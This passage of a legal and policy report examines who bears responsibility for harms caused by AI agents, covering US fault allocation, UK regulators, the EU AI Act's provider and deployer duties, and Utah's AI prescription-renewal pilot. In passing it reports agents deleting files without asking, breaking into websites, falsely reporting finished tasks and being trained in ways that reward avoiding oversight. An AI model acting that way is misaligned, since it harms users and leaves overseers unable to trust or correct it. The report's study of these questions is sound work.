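Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that somebody else was more at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen what happened. The last defence could in effect revive the autonomy argument, since a developer can seldom predict a particular mistake. Much depends on how precisely courts expect people to foresee harm. Yao notes Anat Lior's argument that foreseeing the general kind of failure should be enough. Anyone could predict that an agent able to make commitments might make a bad one, even if nobody could have predicted a sponsorship deal in Davos. Yao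 replies that this may establish a duty of care without showing how to divide the blame.

Connecticut's narrower rule, SB 5, has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, divides fault between the developers and deployers of automated technology according to how much each was to blame, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. The law applies when the technology materially influences an important decision about someone and that person sues under state discrimination law. In a dispute like Mobley's, a court could therefore assign part of the fault to the vendor and part to the employer.

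British regulators have mostly relied on existing law. On 30 October 2026 the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom issued a joint statement through their shared forum, the DRCF. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) says the statement covers how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. On 16 November the four regulators sent ministers a letter about what they expect from companies that sell these agents (DRCF (2026)).

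On 8 October the ICO said it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about their recent agent tests. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely 2026, *AI agents*). The ICO has not found that any of the four broke the law. It admitted that the way companies now train large models makes it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and it has raised this with the government.

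The FCA's position could have more effect on who counts as an operator. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation as their agents become able to arrange loans, handle payments or make investment decisions for consumers. The developer would then have to follow rules written for financial firms, even if no one had lost money. A software company might not expect this if it thinks of its agent as a product.

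### Where jurors put the machine's share of the blame

Jurors might blame an AI even if the law does not hold it responsible. American juries often divide fault by percentage, and the split determines how much each party pays. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the AI's share of the blame when people cannot assign any to the AI. They recruited 199 people in the United States through the research website Prolific. Each person judged two of four fictional incidents: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

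The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last round, the participants learned some rules about who pays and saw what their percentages meant in dollars.

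About 36% of the participants blamed the AI in at least one of their two cases. Participants blamed it more often when the deployer had helped cause the harm. In the data-loss case, one participant gave the AI 65% of the blame because it had deleted important files "without checking with anyone first".

When participants could no longer assign a share to the AI, they often gave its share to someone other than the company that had deployed it. One participant had first assigned 10% to the victim of the manuscript leak, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, this person raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%.

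The size of this effect depends on the comparison. Compared with the deployer taking on the AI's whole share of the blame, some of that share went to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). But the victim and the user also get a little more blame when a person simply scales up everyone else's share. After allowing for that, the figure was 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people actively move blame away from the deployer, because the higher one assumes that the deployer should have taken the AI's whole share.

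The difference could cost a victim a lot of money. The table shows three ways of reassigning that participant's 15% when the loss is $100,000 and the user has no money. It assumes that the victim's own share of the fault reduces the compensation by the same percentage.

| Who takes on the AI's 15% | Victim / deployer / user | Victim collects if each party pays only its own share | Victim collects if the deployer must also cover the user |
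|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Everyone, in proportion | 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| The participant's actual choice | 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The last column shows joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault. Nguyen and colleagues want it to apply whenever companies or people carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a harm that can't be split up. It would protect victims when blame moves to a user who can't pay, but it wouldn't help in the 23 judgements where only the victim's share of the blame grew.

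One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The last round of the experiment tested this by telling some participants about rules with a sharp threshold, including joint and several liability. Only 10 of 258 judgements crossed the threshold after participants learned the rule, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not heard of it. Across all the rules, the estimated rise in results that favoured the victim was 3.9 percentage points. Some participants whose judgements crossed the threshold gave new reasons that didn't mention money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly the 51% needed to make it pay everyone's share, citing a promise about data safety that was not in the story.

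Another objection is that the rule is unfair to the deployer, and the experiment can't settle whether it is. Under the full version of the rule, a deployer that was 1% to blame for a $100,000 loss could owe $99,000 if the victim was also 1% to blame and the user couldn't pay.

The participants read short stories alone, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors to argue with. Real jurors would also never see the AI listed as a possible culprit, so they would not first assign it 15% and then have to withdraw it.

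Vicarious liability is another remedy, and it would also help when blame shifts to the victim. When an employer is vicariously liable, American courts add the employee's whole share of the fault to the employer's. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court combined the shares into 64%, which passed the state's 60% threshold for making the employer pay the full award. If the law treated a deployed AI like an employee, jurors could openly assign 15% of the fault to the AI, and the court would add that 15% to the deploying company's share.

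## Does the EU AI Act's split between providers and deployers hold for agents?

The EU AI Act gives some duties to the companies that make AI systems (providers) and others to the organisations that use them (deployers). These duties apply before an AI's mistake has hurt anyone, whereas courts divide the blame afterwards. A company that neglects its duties may be fined or have to withdraw its product.

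### Model providers, system providers and deployers

The Act gives most of its duties to model providers, system providers and deployers. Model providers develop general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. System providers turn a model into a finished product, such as a recruitment agent, and offer it under their own name. *Article 3*, an official European Commission copy of the Act's definitions, defines a deployer as any person or organisation that uses an AI system "under its authority". One company can belong to all three groups, as OpenAI would if it used its own agent to hire engineers.

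Model providers must document their models, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangers and reduce them, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the models. Providers that sign a voluntary code of practice commit to assessing four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

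A company that adapts somebody else's model rarely becomes a model provider. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that, under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, the adaptation would have to use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. A firm that trains an existing model a little further to read CVs is therefore only a system provider.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face seems to fit this exclusion, so the duties of model providers may not have applied to it.

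### How a purpose makes an agent high-risk

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" ones. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or because its intended use falls within one of eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, policing and the courts. Systems in these areas can be exempt if they pose no significant risk.

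The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This definition works well for a machine with one job, but two agents with the same design can carry very different duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* compares an agent that screens CVs, which is high-risk, with one that summarises meeting notes, which is subject only to the Act's transparency rules.

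Having a human make the final decision does not change the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's reading of draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026. Workday's argument in its American lawsuit, that recruiters decide whom to reject, would therefore not take its tools off the EU's high-risk list.

Companies also can't avoid the high-risk label by splitting a task among several agents. If one agent collects candidates' work histories and another ranks them, the two count as a single system, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

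For high-risk systems, providers' duties come mainly from Articles 9 to 16 of the Act, and deployers' duties mainly from *Article 26* (European Commission).

| | System provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify and reduce them throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions; stop using the system and warn others if it seems dangerous |
| Data | Check the data used for training and testing, including for bias | Check that any data it supplies is relevant and representative |
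| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor and interrupt it | Appoint people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Performance | Make the system suitably accurate, robust and secure | Monitor it in use |
| Before use | Assess whether it complies, add the CE mark and register it | Tell workers and their representatives, if they will be subject to it |
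| People affected | Give the deployer enough information to use the system properly | Tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them |

The provider of a recruitment agent carries out the assessment itself, much as an American carmaker would judge its own safety case under the SELF DRIVE bill. Biometrics is the only one of the eight sensitive areas where some systems may need an outside assessor.

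None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Act's bans on certain practices, its rules for model providers, and most of its transparency rules already apply.

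### A recruitment agent

Suppose it is January 2028. A software firm has built a recruitment agent on another company's model and sold it to a Spanish supermarket chain. The agent screens CVs, ranks candidates, interviews them by chat, books meetings with recruiters and drafts rejection emails. The software firm is the system provider and the chain is the deployer.

The Act divides the work sensibly here because each company's duties match what it can see and change, which was also the reason for dividing responsibility between carmakers and drivers. The software firm can test whether the agent gives older applicants lower scores, decide what the agent logs, and tell customers to have a recruiter confirm each rejection. The chain can see whom the agent rejects. If the chain has reason to think that normal use of the agent puts applicants' rights at risk, it must stop using the agent and tell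 the software firm and the authorities.

The division is less clear if the chain doesn't buy a recruitment product but instead takes a general office agent and writes its own instructions for choosing cashiers. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The chain might have done the last of these. It would then need to carry out the assessment, write the technical documentation and attach the CE mark for software that it did not build and can't inspect.

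Whether this happens depends on who decides what a general-purpose agent is for. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user decides, because the user chooses the task. This makes practical sense, but the Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intended.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) puts more responsibility on the provider. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding a use only in the terms of service is not enough, so a developer that forbids hiring in its terms but advertises the agent with a video of a manager ranking CVs would still have a high-risk system. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with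 them.

Providers therefore have a strong reason to exclude hiring clearly and everywhere. That exclusion also affects how much help a deployer can get if it becomes the provider. The original provider normally has to cooperate, which the Omnibus spelled out as supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

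The chain could end up in any of four positions.

| How the chain gets its agent | Who is the provider of the high-risk system? | What help does Article 25(2) give the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys an agent sold for recruitment | The seller | None needed, because the chain is only a deployer |
| Uses a general agent advertised for any office task, with hiring excluded only in the terms | The seller, under the draft guidelines | None needed |
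| Uses a general agent whose seller excludes all high-risk uses clearly and consistently | The chain | None |
| Uses a meeting scheduler to choose candidates, although its seller never mentioned high-risk uses | The chain | Documentation, known failures and access for testing |

The duty to cooperate may therefore have little effect for general-purpose agents, because a seller that clearly excludes high-risk uses owes no help, and one that doesn't is probably already the provider. The duty would matter more for narrow products like the meeting scheduler, whose sellers never considered that they might be used in hiring.

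The chain could make one other argument, that the office agent's seller is now its supplier. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service for it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. But the seller would reply that it had forbidden this use, and it is unclear whether the chain could make it sign an agreement.

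These companies may also answer to different authorities. In the original example, a national authority supervises the software firm and the chain, while the AI Office supervises the model developer. If one company supplied both the model and the recruitment agent, the AI Office alone would supervise that company, but the national authority would still supervise the chain. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and the courts.

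Putting the model and the agent under one authority makes sense, because a fault could lie in either. But the chain can also contribute to a harmful decision, for instance by letting the agent send rejections without review. A national authority that suspects the developer is at fault would have to ask the AI Office to investigate, and could wait up to four months to learn whether it will.

### A personal agent with no deployer

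Suppose a father in Madrid uses a personal agent, running on its developer's servers, to answer email, book travel and order groceries. The developer is the provider, but the father is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes people who use AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity".

This makes little difference when the agent buys groceries, because that is not a high-risk use and the duties in Article 26 would not apply even if he were a deployer. A freelancer who used the same agent to send invoices would be a deployer but would not have those duties either.

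The exclusion matters more if the father asks the agent to choose a nanny from 60 applicants. Selecting job applicants is a high-risk use, but hiring someone to look after your own children is arguably a personal activity. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists this exclusion among the definitions that need careful interpretation. If the hiring is personal, nobody has a deployer's duty to oversee the ranking or to tell the applicants that an AI helped choose, protections that someone applying to be a cashier at the supermarket would have.

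The Act does recognise that AI can affect people who are not using it, in the same introductory paragraph that explains who is a deployer (DATUREX, *Recital 13*). But the exclusion depends on why somebody uses the system, not on whom it affects.

If the agent's developer had clearly excluded hiring, a literal reading of Article 25 could make the father the provider of a high-risk AI system. The article applies to deployers and any "other third-party" who changes a system's purpose, and the exemption for personal use covers only the duties of deployers. The agent would then need a CE mark before he could use it to choose a nanny. A court would probably avoid that result.

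### Could the company hosting the agent be the deployer?

The developer, which runs the agent, is the obvious candidate for the missing deployer. The father chooses the goal, but the developer's servers carry out each step, and the developer can restrict the agent or switch it off. The agent arguably works under the developer's authority. The developer is also running a business, so its activity is not personal.

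The Act's wording makes this argument difficult. Its definition of putting a system into service distinguishes between supplying it to a deployer and for one's own use, and a company that hosts an agent for customers looks more like it is doing the first. The Omnibus also refers to "providers retaining effective control over AI systems", for instance through a web interface. If keeping control made a company a deployer, legislators would have had good reason to say so there. And since the definition of a deployer excludes cases where "the AI system is used" for a personal activity, a court might decide that the father's purpose excludes the developer too.

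A travel agency that used the same software to plan customers' holidays would be a deployer, even though the holidays are personal, because the agency would be using the AI to do its own work. The developer of a personal agent can say that it only sells software, which the customer then uses. That distinction becomes less clear as the agent does more of the work. If a customer pays a monthly fee and types "plan me a week in Portugal", it is hard to see much difference between the developer's service and the agency's.

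Calling the host a deployer would add few duties, because the developer, as the provider of a high-risk system, would already have to monitor it after sale, keep the logs it controls and correct faults. The main new duties would be to appoint people to oversee the agent in use and to inform those it makes decisions about, such as the 60 nannies. Informing them would be fairly easy, because the agent could add a line to its emails. Overseeing millions of private errands would be much harder, and many customers would not want the developer's staff to read their messages.

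Some duties that protect other people don't depend on there being a deployer. The law firm Covington explains that providers of systems that interact directly with people must design them to make clear that they are AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that an agent affects many people besides its user, including those who receive its emails or whose accounts it changes. Identifying and informing all of them is difficult, especially if the agent acts through another company's software and never contacts them.

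### When the agent changes after sale

Suppose the supermarket's agent remembers which candidates the recruiters choose to interview. After six months it has learned that they seldom pick people with career gaps, and it begins to rank such people lower, although nobody has changed the software or its purpose. This puts mothers who took time off at a disadvantage.

Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance. A change that alters the purpose the provider assessed also counts. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. If the software firm had planned for the agent to learn recruiters' preferences, and had tested the likely effects, the new behaviour might be within the original assessment. If not, it could be a substantial modification.

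It is also unclear who made the change. Under Article 25, a company that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider. The chain's recruiters supplied the examples the agent learned from, but they were only choosing candidates. The software firm let the agent learn but did not decide what it learned. The firm will probably remain responsible because no one else has clearly become the provider, but it may not know that the agent has changed.

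*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A provider that can't tell how its agent has changed can't show that the agent still matches the version it assessed. Some agents that learn may still be able to comply. The software firm could record each change to the agent's memory, rerun its bias tests every month and return to an earlier version if the results got worse. It could also stop the agent from remembering anything between vacancies, although customers might find the agent less useful.

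If a type of high-risk system is already on the market when these rules begin to apply, its provider can keep selling it without meeting them until the design changes significantly. An agent that learns from its users could behave quite differently in 2029 with the same design. Replacing the underlying model would more plausibly count as a design change, and most developers do that often.

An agent can also behave differently depending on where it is deployed. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the vending machine agent that had improved in Anthropic's own office lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal. A provider that tested only in its own office would have missed these failures, so it depends on deployers to report what happens elsewhere.

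### Who actually watches the agent?

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers must appoint the people who do it. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their staff when carrying out the oversight measures the provider recommends. For example, a provider of hiring software can advise an employer to check every rejection, but it can't decide how many recruiters the employer has.

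If the agent proposes 5,000 rejections and one recruiter reviews them in an eight-hour day, the recruiter has less than six seconds for each. An authority could say that the chain had not given the recruiter the "necessary support" that the Act requires. The chain could dispute this because the Act sets no minimum review time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that a person in the recruiter's position may become a "liability sponge", much like Elish's "moral crumple zone".

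The timing of a review also matters. Checking a log at the end of the week is enough for an agent that sorts CVs into folders, but not for one that has already emailed 5,000 people. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that irreversible actions may need approval in advance. The software could pause only the steps that depend on the disputed decision, so that the agent could keep booking interviews for other candidates while a recruiter considered one rejection.

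Oversight can also fail because the agent gives people false information. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes tests in which agents reported finishing a task when they had not. It also warns that training can reward a model for avoiding oversight, so an instruction to obey may not be reliable. An agent that only needs to summarise emails should therefore be technically unable to send or delete them. Providers can build in this kind of limit so that safety depends less on how attentive the deployer is.

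### Outside tools and incident reports

An agent often relies on other companies' software. The supermarket's agent might use one company's calendar, another's video-call software and a third's database of qualifications. The software firm must have written agreements with its suppliers, except those that publish free, open-source tools. Developers of general-purpose AI models need an agreement even if their models are open-source.

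This works for suppliers that the firm chose in advance. But an agent with a web browser can find a new source halfway through a task. Suppose it looks up a candidate on a website that has mixed up the records of two people with the same name, and rejects the candidate because of the error. The website's owner may not know that the agent exists and has not agreed to anything. The firm could limit the agent to approved sites, which would make it safer but less capable.

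Model developers also have information that system providers need. They must give those providers a good understanding of what a model can and can't do, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider this duty too vague. A developer might say that its model does well on most tasks and add a general warning about mistakes. That would not help the software firm predict errors with Spanish CVs.

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, and sooner in the worst cases. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

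Proving the link is harder when several companies contribute to one decision. If the agent rejects 300 older applicants in March, the cause might be the model, the software firm's scoring rules or the chain's settings. The software firm doesn't have to identify the cause before reporting, because a reasonable likelihood of a link is enough. But somebody first has to notice that the rejections form a pattern. Each applicant sees only one rejection, and the software firm may not see the results, so reporting depends on the chain checking for a pattern, which it may be reluctant to do.

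In private use, there is no deployer to report problems, so the developer would have to rely on its own monitoring and on complaints. Many of an agent's mistakes would not count as serious incidents. If an agent spent €5,000 on a holiday that nobody wanted, or entered a website without permission but did no damage, the Act would usually not require a report.

### Few rules on what an agent may do

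The AI Act has very few conduct rules for agents. Suppose a personal agent in Madrid broke into a gym's booking system and took another customer's place, as one allegedly did in Australia.

Under the Act, booking a gym class is not a high-risk use, and the user is not a deployer. If the agent runs on one of the most powerful models, the model's developer must assess the risk of cyberattacks, but the Act is concerned with large-scale harm, not the loss of one place in a class. An authority might find that nobody had broken the Act, even though the agent had done something that could be a crime if a person did it.

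The result might not change much even if the agent were high-risk because its developer had advertised it for every possible task. The authority could then ask whether the developer had managed the risks and made the agent robust and secure, but as with other product rules, it would be judging the agent's design rather than the booking. Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the article therefore does too little about harm that emerges unexpectedly in use. They also find that the Act treats robustness mainly as protection against technical faults, which leaves out most cases where an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted.

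The Act's list of banned practices is the closest thing it has to a set of conduct rules. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* identifies the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people as particularly relevant to agents. An agent that pressured a confused pensioner into buying insurance might fall under these bans if its conduct was likely to cause significant harm.

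The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks them by offering a system meant to make such content, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces it. A deployer breaks them only by deliberately using a system to make such content.

The provider's part of these bans could work for agents too, because an authority can look at what the system does and whether the provider took reasonable steps to prevent it, without having to find out what the AI or anyone else intended. But legislators have written such a rule for only a few harms, and it still wouldn't cover a rare mistake that nobody could reproduce. The deployer's part still doesn't cover someone who makes the images at home for private reasons, because that person is not a deployer, though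 criminal law may apply to them.

### A poor fit or a workable one?

The Commission says the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models "are sufficient to cover AI agents". That is probably right, and hardly anyone disputes it, but it addresses only whether the Act applies. The Commission also describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and has sought outside help to evaluate their safety.

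Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers agents but think it fits them badly. In their view, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, its risks stay fairly stable and each company has a distinct role. The supermarket's agent puts all three assumptions in doubt because its memory changes, it uses outside tools and its customer may become its provider.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the role the Act gives deployers, who choose an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings and may have the most control over what it does. Yet the only deployer duties they consider relevant to performance are monitoring and keeping logs. The duty to appoint competent overseers should also help, but the chain can meet it without giving them much time.

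Gardhouse and colleagues are more positive about the rules for the most powerful models. Under the code of practice, developers should test models with tools and over long tasks, and keep reassessing them after release. This could reveal problems before thousands of companies build agents on the same model, but it is less likely to reveal what one supermarket's agent will learn from its recruiters.

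*AI Agents Under EU Law* offers providers a twelve-step method for complying, based on a complete list of what the agent does, what data it uses, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. For the supermarket's agent, reading a CV means data protection law applies, and ranking candidates makes the system high-risk. The provider could then decide which actions need approval.

The level of oversight could also vary from one decision to the next. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives the example of a credit score close to the cut-off, where a mistake is more likely and a human should look more carefully. A recruitment agent could likewise flag candidates who narrowly miss an interview for closer review, which would be a better use of the recruiter's time than spending six seconds on every application. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that no existing software fully provides this kind of control.

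The two papers differ most over behaviour that nobody foresaw. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that it falls outside the provider's duty to manage risks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats untraceable changes as a reason a high-risk agent can't comply at all. Both could be right, since a provider might manage every risk it is required to and still be unable to prove that its agent remained accurate and fair.

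If so, the Act may be stricter about hiring than its critics suggest. It seems reasonable to keep an agent out of recruitment because its provider can't explain how it has changed, and providers could respond by building agents that are easier to trace. The criticism is much stronger for general-purpose personal agents. Most of their tasks are not high-risk, so their providers don't have to show any of this, and the people who use them at home have no duties as deployers.

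The European Commission is preparing further guidelines on how companies share responsibility and on what counts as a substantial modification, according to its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. These could settle whether the supermarket becomes a provider and when a learning agent needs a new assessment. They could also explain where personal use ends, which might help the applicants for the nanny's job. Making private users responsible for what their agents do would require amending the Act.

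## Who licenses an AI that practises medicine or law?

The EU AI Act has few rules about who may do a particular job, but American states require people to have a licence to practise medicine or law, and they can lose it for doing the work badly. AI systems now renew prescriptions and draft court filings, but the boards that license doctors and lawyers have no way to examine or discipline software.

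### The device and the doctor

Federal and state governments divide the regulation of medicine much as they do for cars. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but generally doesn't regulate how doctors practise. State boards license doctors, investigate complaints and discipline those who treat patients badly.

The FDA judges a medical device for a stated use, and the device must "demonstrate a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). A medical board checks doctors' training before licensing them and can later investigate how a doctor treated a single patient. If a doctor ignores a correct reading from a heart monitor, the board can discipline the doctor, but the FDA has no reason to examine the monitor.

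Congress excluded some software from device regulation if it only advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for its advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) reports that the FDA relaxed its approach to such software further in January 2026, but kept its oversight of software that substitutes for clinical judgment.

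Software that diagnoses or prescribes by itself does a doctor's job, but the FDA can review it only as a device. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that device review is better suited to a tool that reads CT scans than to a model that can also choose doses and counsel patients. A state board could discipline a doctor who supervises the software, or try to stop its maker from practising without a licence, but it can't put the software itself on probation after a bad prescription.

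The FDA may begin to act more like a licensing board. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI that proposes a "competency assessment", loosely based on how doctors train and qualify. A system would go through benchmark tests and clinical confirmation before it reached patients. Like the SELF DRIVE bill, the proposal would use a product rule to test whether a system can do a job. Comments closed in October.

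### Utah's AI prescriber

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

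The AI can renew about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, depression and asthma. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But it recommends requiring recent test results for some blood thinners and a blood pressure drug on the list, which suggests the original selection was too broad. It also recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

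The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has received, but not whether their kidney function has worsened since the last prescription. The office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record but decided only to encourage it. One reason was that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so many patients might have no record to retrieve.

Doctors review less of the AI's work as the pilot progresses:

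1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Samples this small can miss rare mistakes. If the AI makes one dangerous renewal in every 1,000, and each patient has one renewal, there is about a 78% chance that the first 250 include no dangerous renewals and about a 29% chance that the first 1,250 include none. In the third phase, each dangerous renewal would have at most a 10% chance of reaching a reviewing doctor, though a pharmacist might still notice it.

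### When a renewal goes wrong

Suppose that in the third phase, the AI renews a blood thinner for a man who has developed a stomach ulcer. The ulcer bleeds badly, and he spends a week in hospital. The state could have disciplined a doctor who carelessly renewed the drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025, removes much of that threat. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice if the company kept to the terms. It made a similar promise to doctors who serve only as the named prescriber and don't deal directly with the patient. The man's prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor whom the division had agreed not to discipline for it.

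The state can demand a plan to fix the problem, add safeguards or cancel the agreement at any time. Cancelling would end the company's protection for all AI renewals, a much stronger response than suspending one doctor. But the agreement sets no fine for a single bad renewal, the same weakness as in California's notices for robotaxis.

The man could still sue. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies and requires Doctronic to cover the state agencies' losses from claims over the pilot. But in its terms of service, Doctronic said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and stopping the other two from applying to AI renewals. It reasoned that the company was exercising the kind of judgment that exposes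 doctors to malpractice claims. It is unclear whether Doctronic has made the changes.

### What the pilot has found

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that after about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Where the AI and doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary patients unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

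Doctors were still approving every renewal, so these results are little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. This was still true in July, when the Associated Press (2026) reported that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, said the system had been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial cases to doctors. By July the state had also removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

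Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study by its own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's 81% of the time. The study is useful evidence about diagnosis, but the pilot is about renewals. Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have required data on renewals first.

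Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient's health and other medicines may have changed. The state refused because doctors were already checking every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state invited the board, which has only an advisory role, to review the pilot's data.

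The agreement was for 12 months, with one possible extension. It is unclear whether Utah has granted the extension, but the state has expanded its wider experiment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports three more pilots in October, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription renewals and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Doctors must still review every acne case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

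The FDA does not appear to have tried to stop Doctronic's AI from renewing prescriptions in Utah. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for permission. The company says its AI is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) welcomes the lack of FDA intervention because it leaves the company free to innovate. Bressman argues that the system meets the FDA's definition of a device. Renewing a prescription can be medical practice even if the software that does it is a device, so Utah's permission doesn't settle whether Doctronic also needs the FDA's.

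### Bills to license AI

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let an AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. The AI would need both state permission and FDA approval, clearance or authorisation, so Utah's permission alone would not be enough for Doctronic. The bill has been in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce since January 2025 and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

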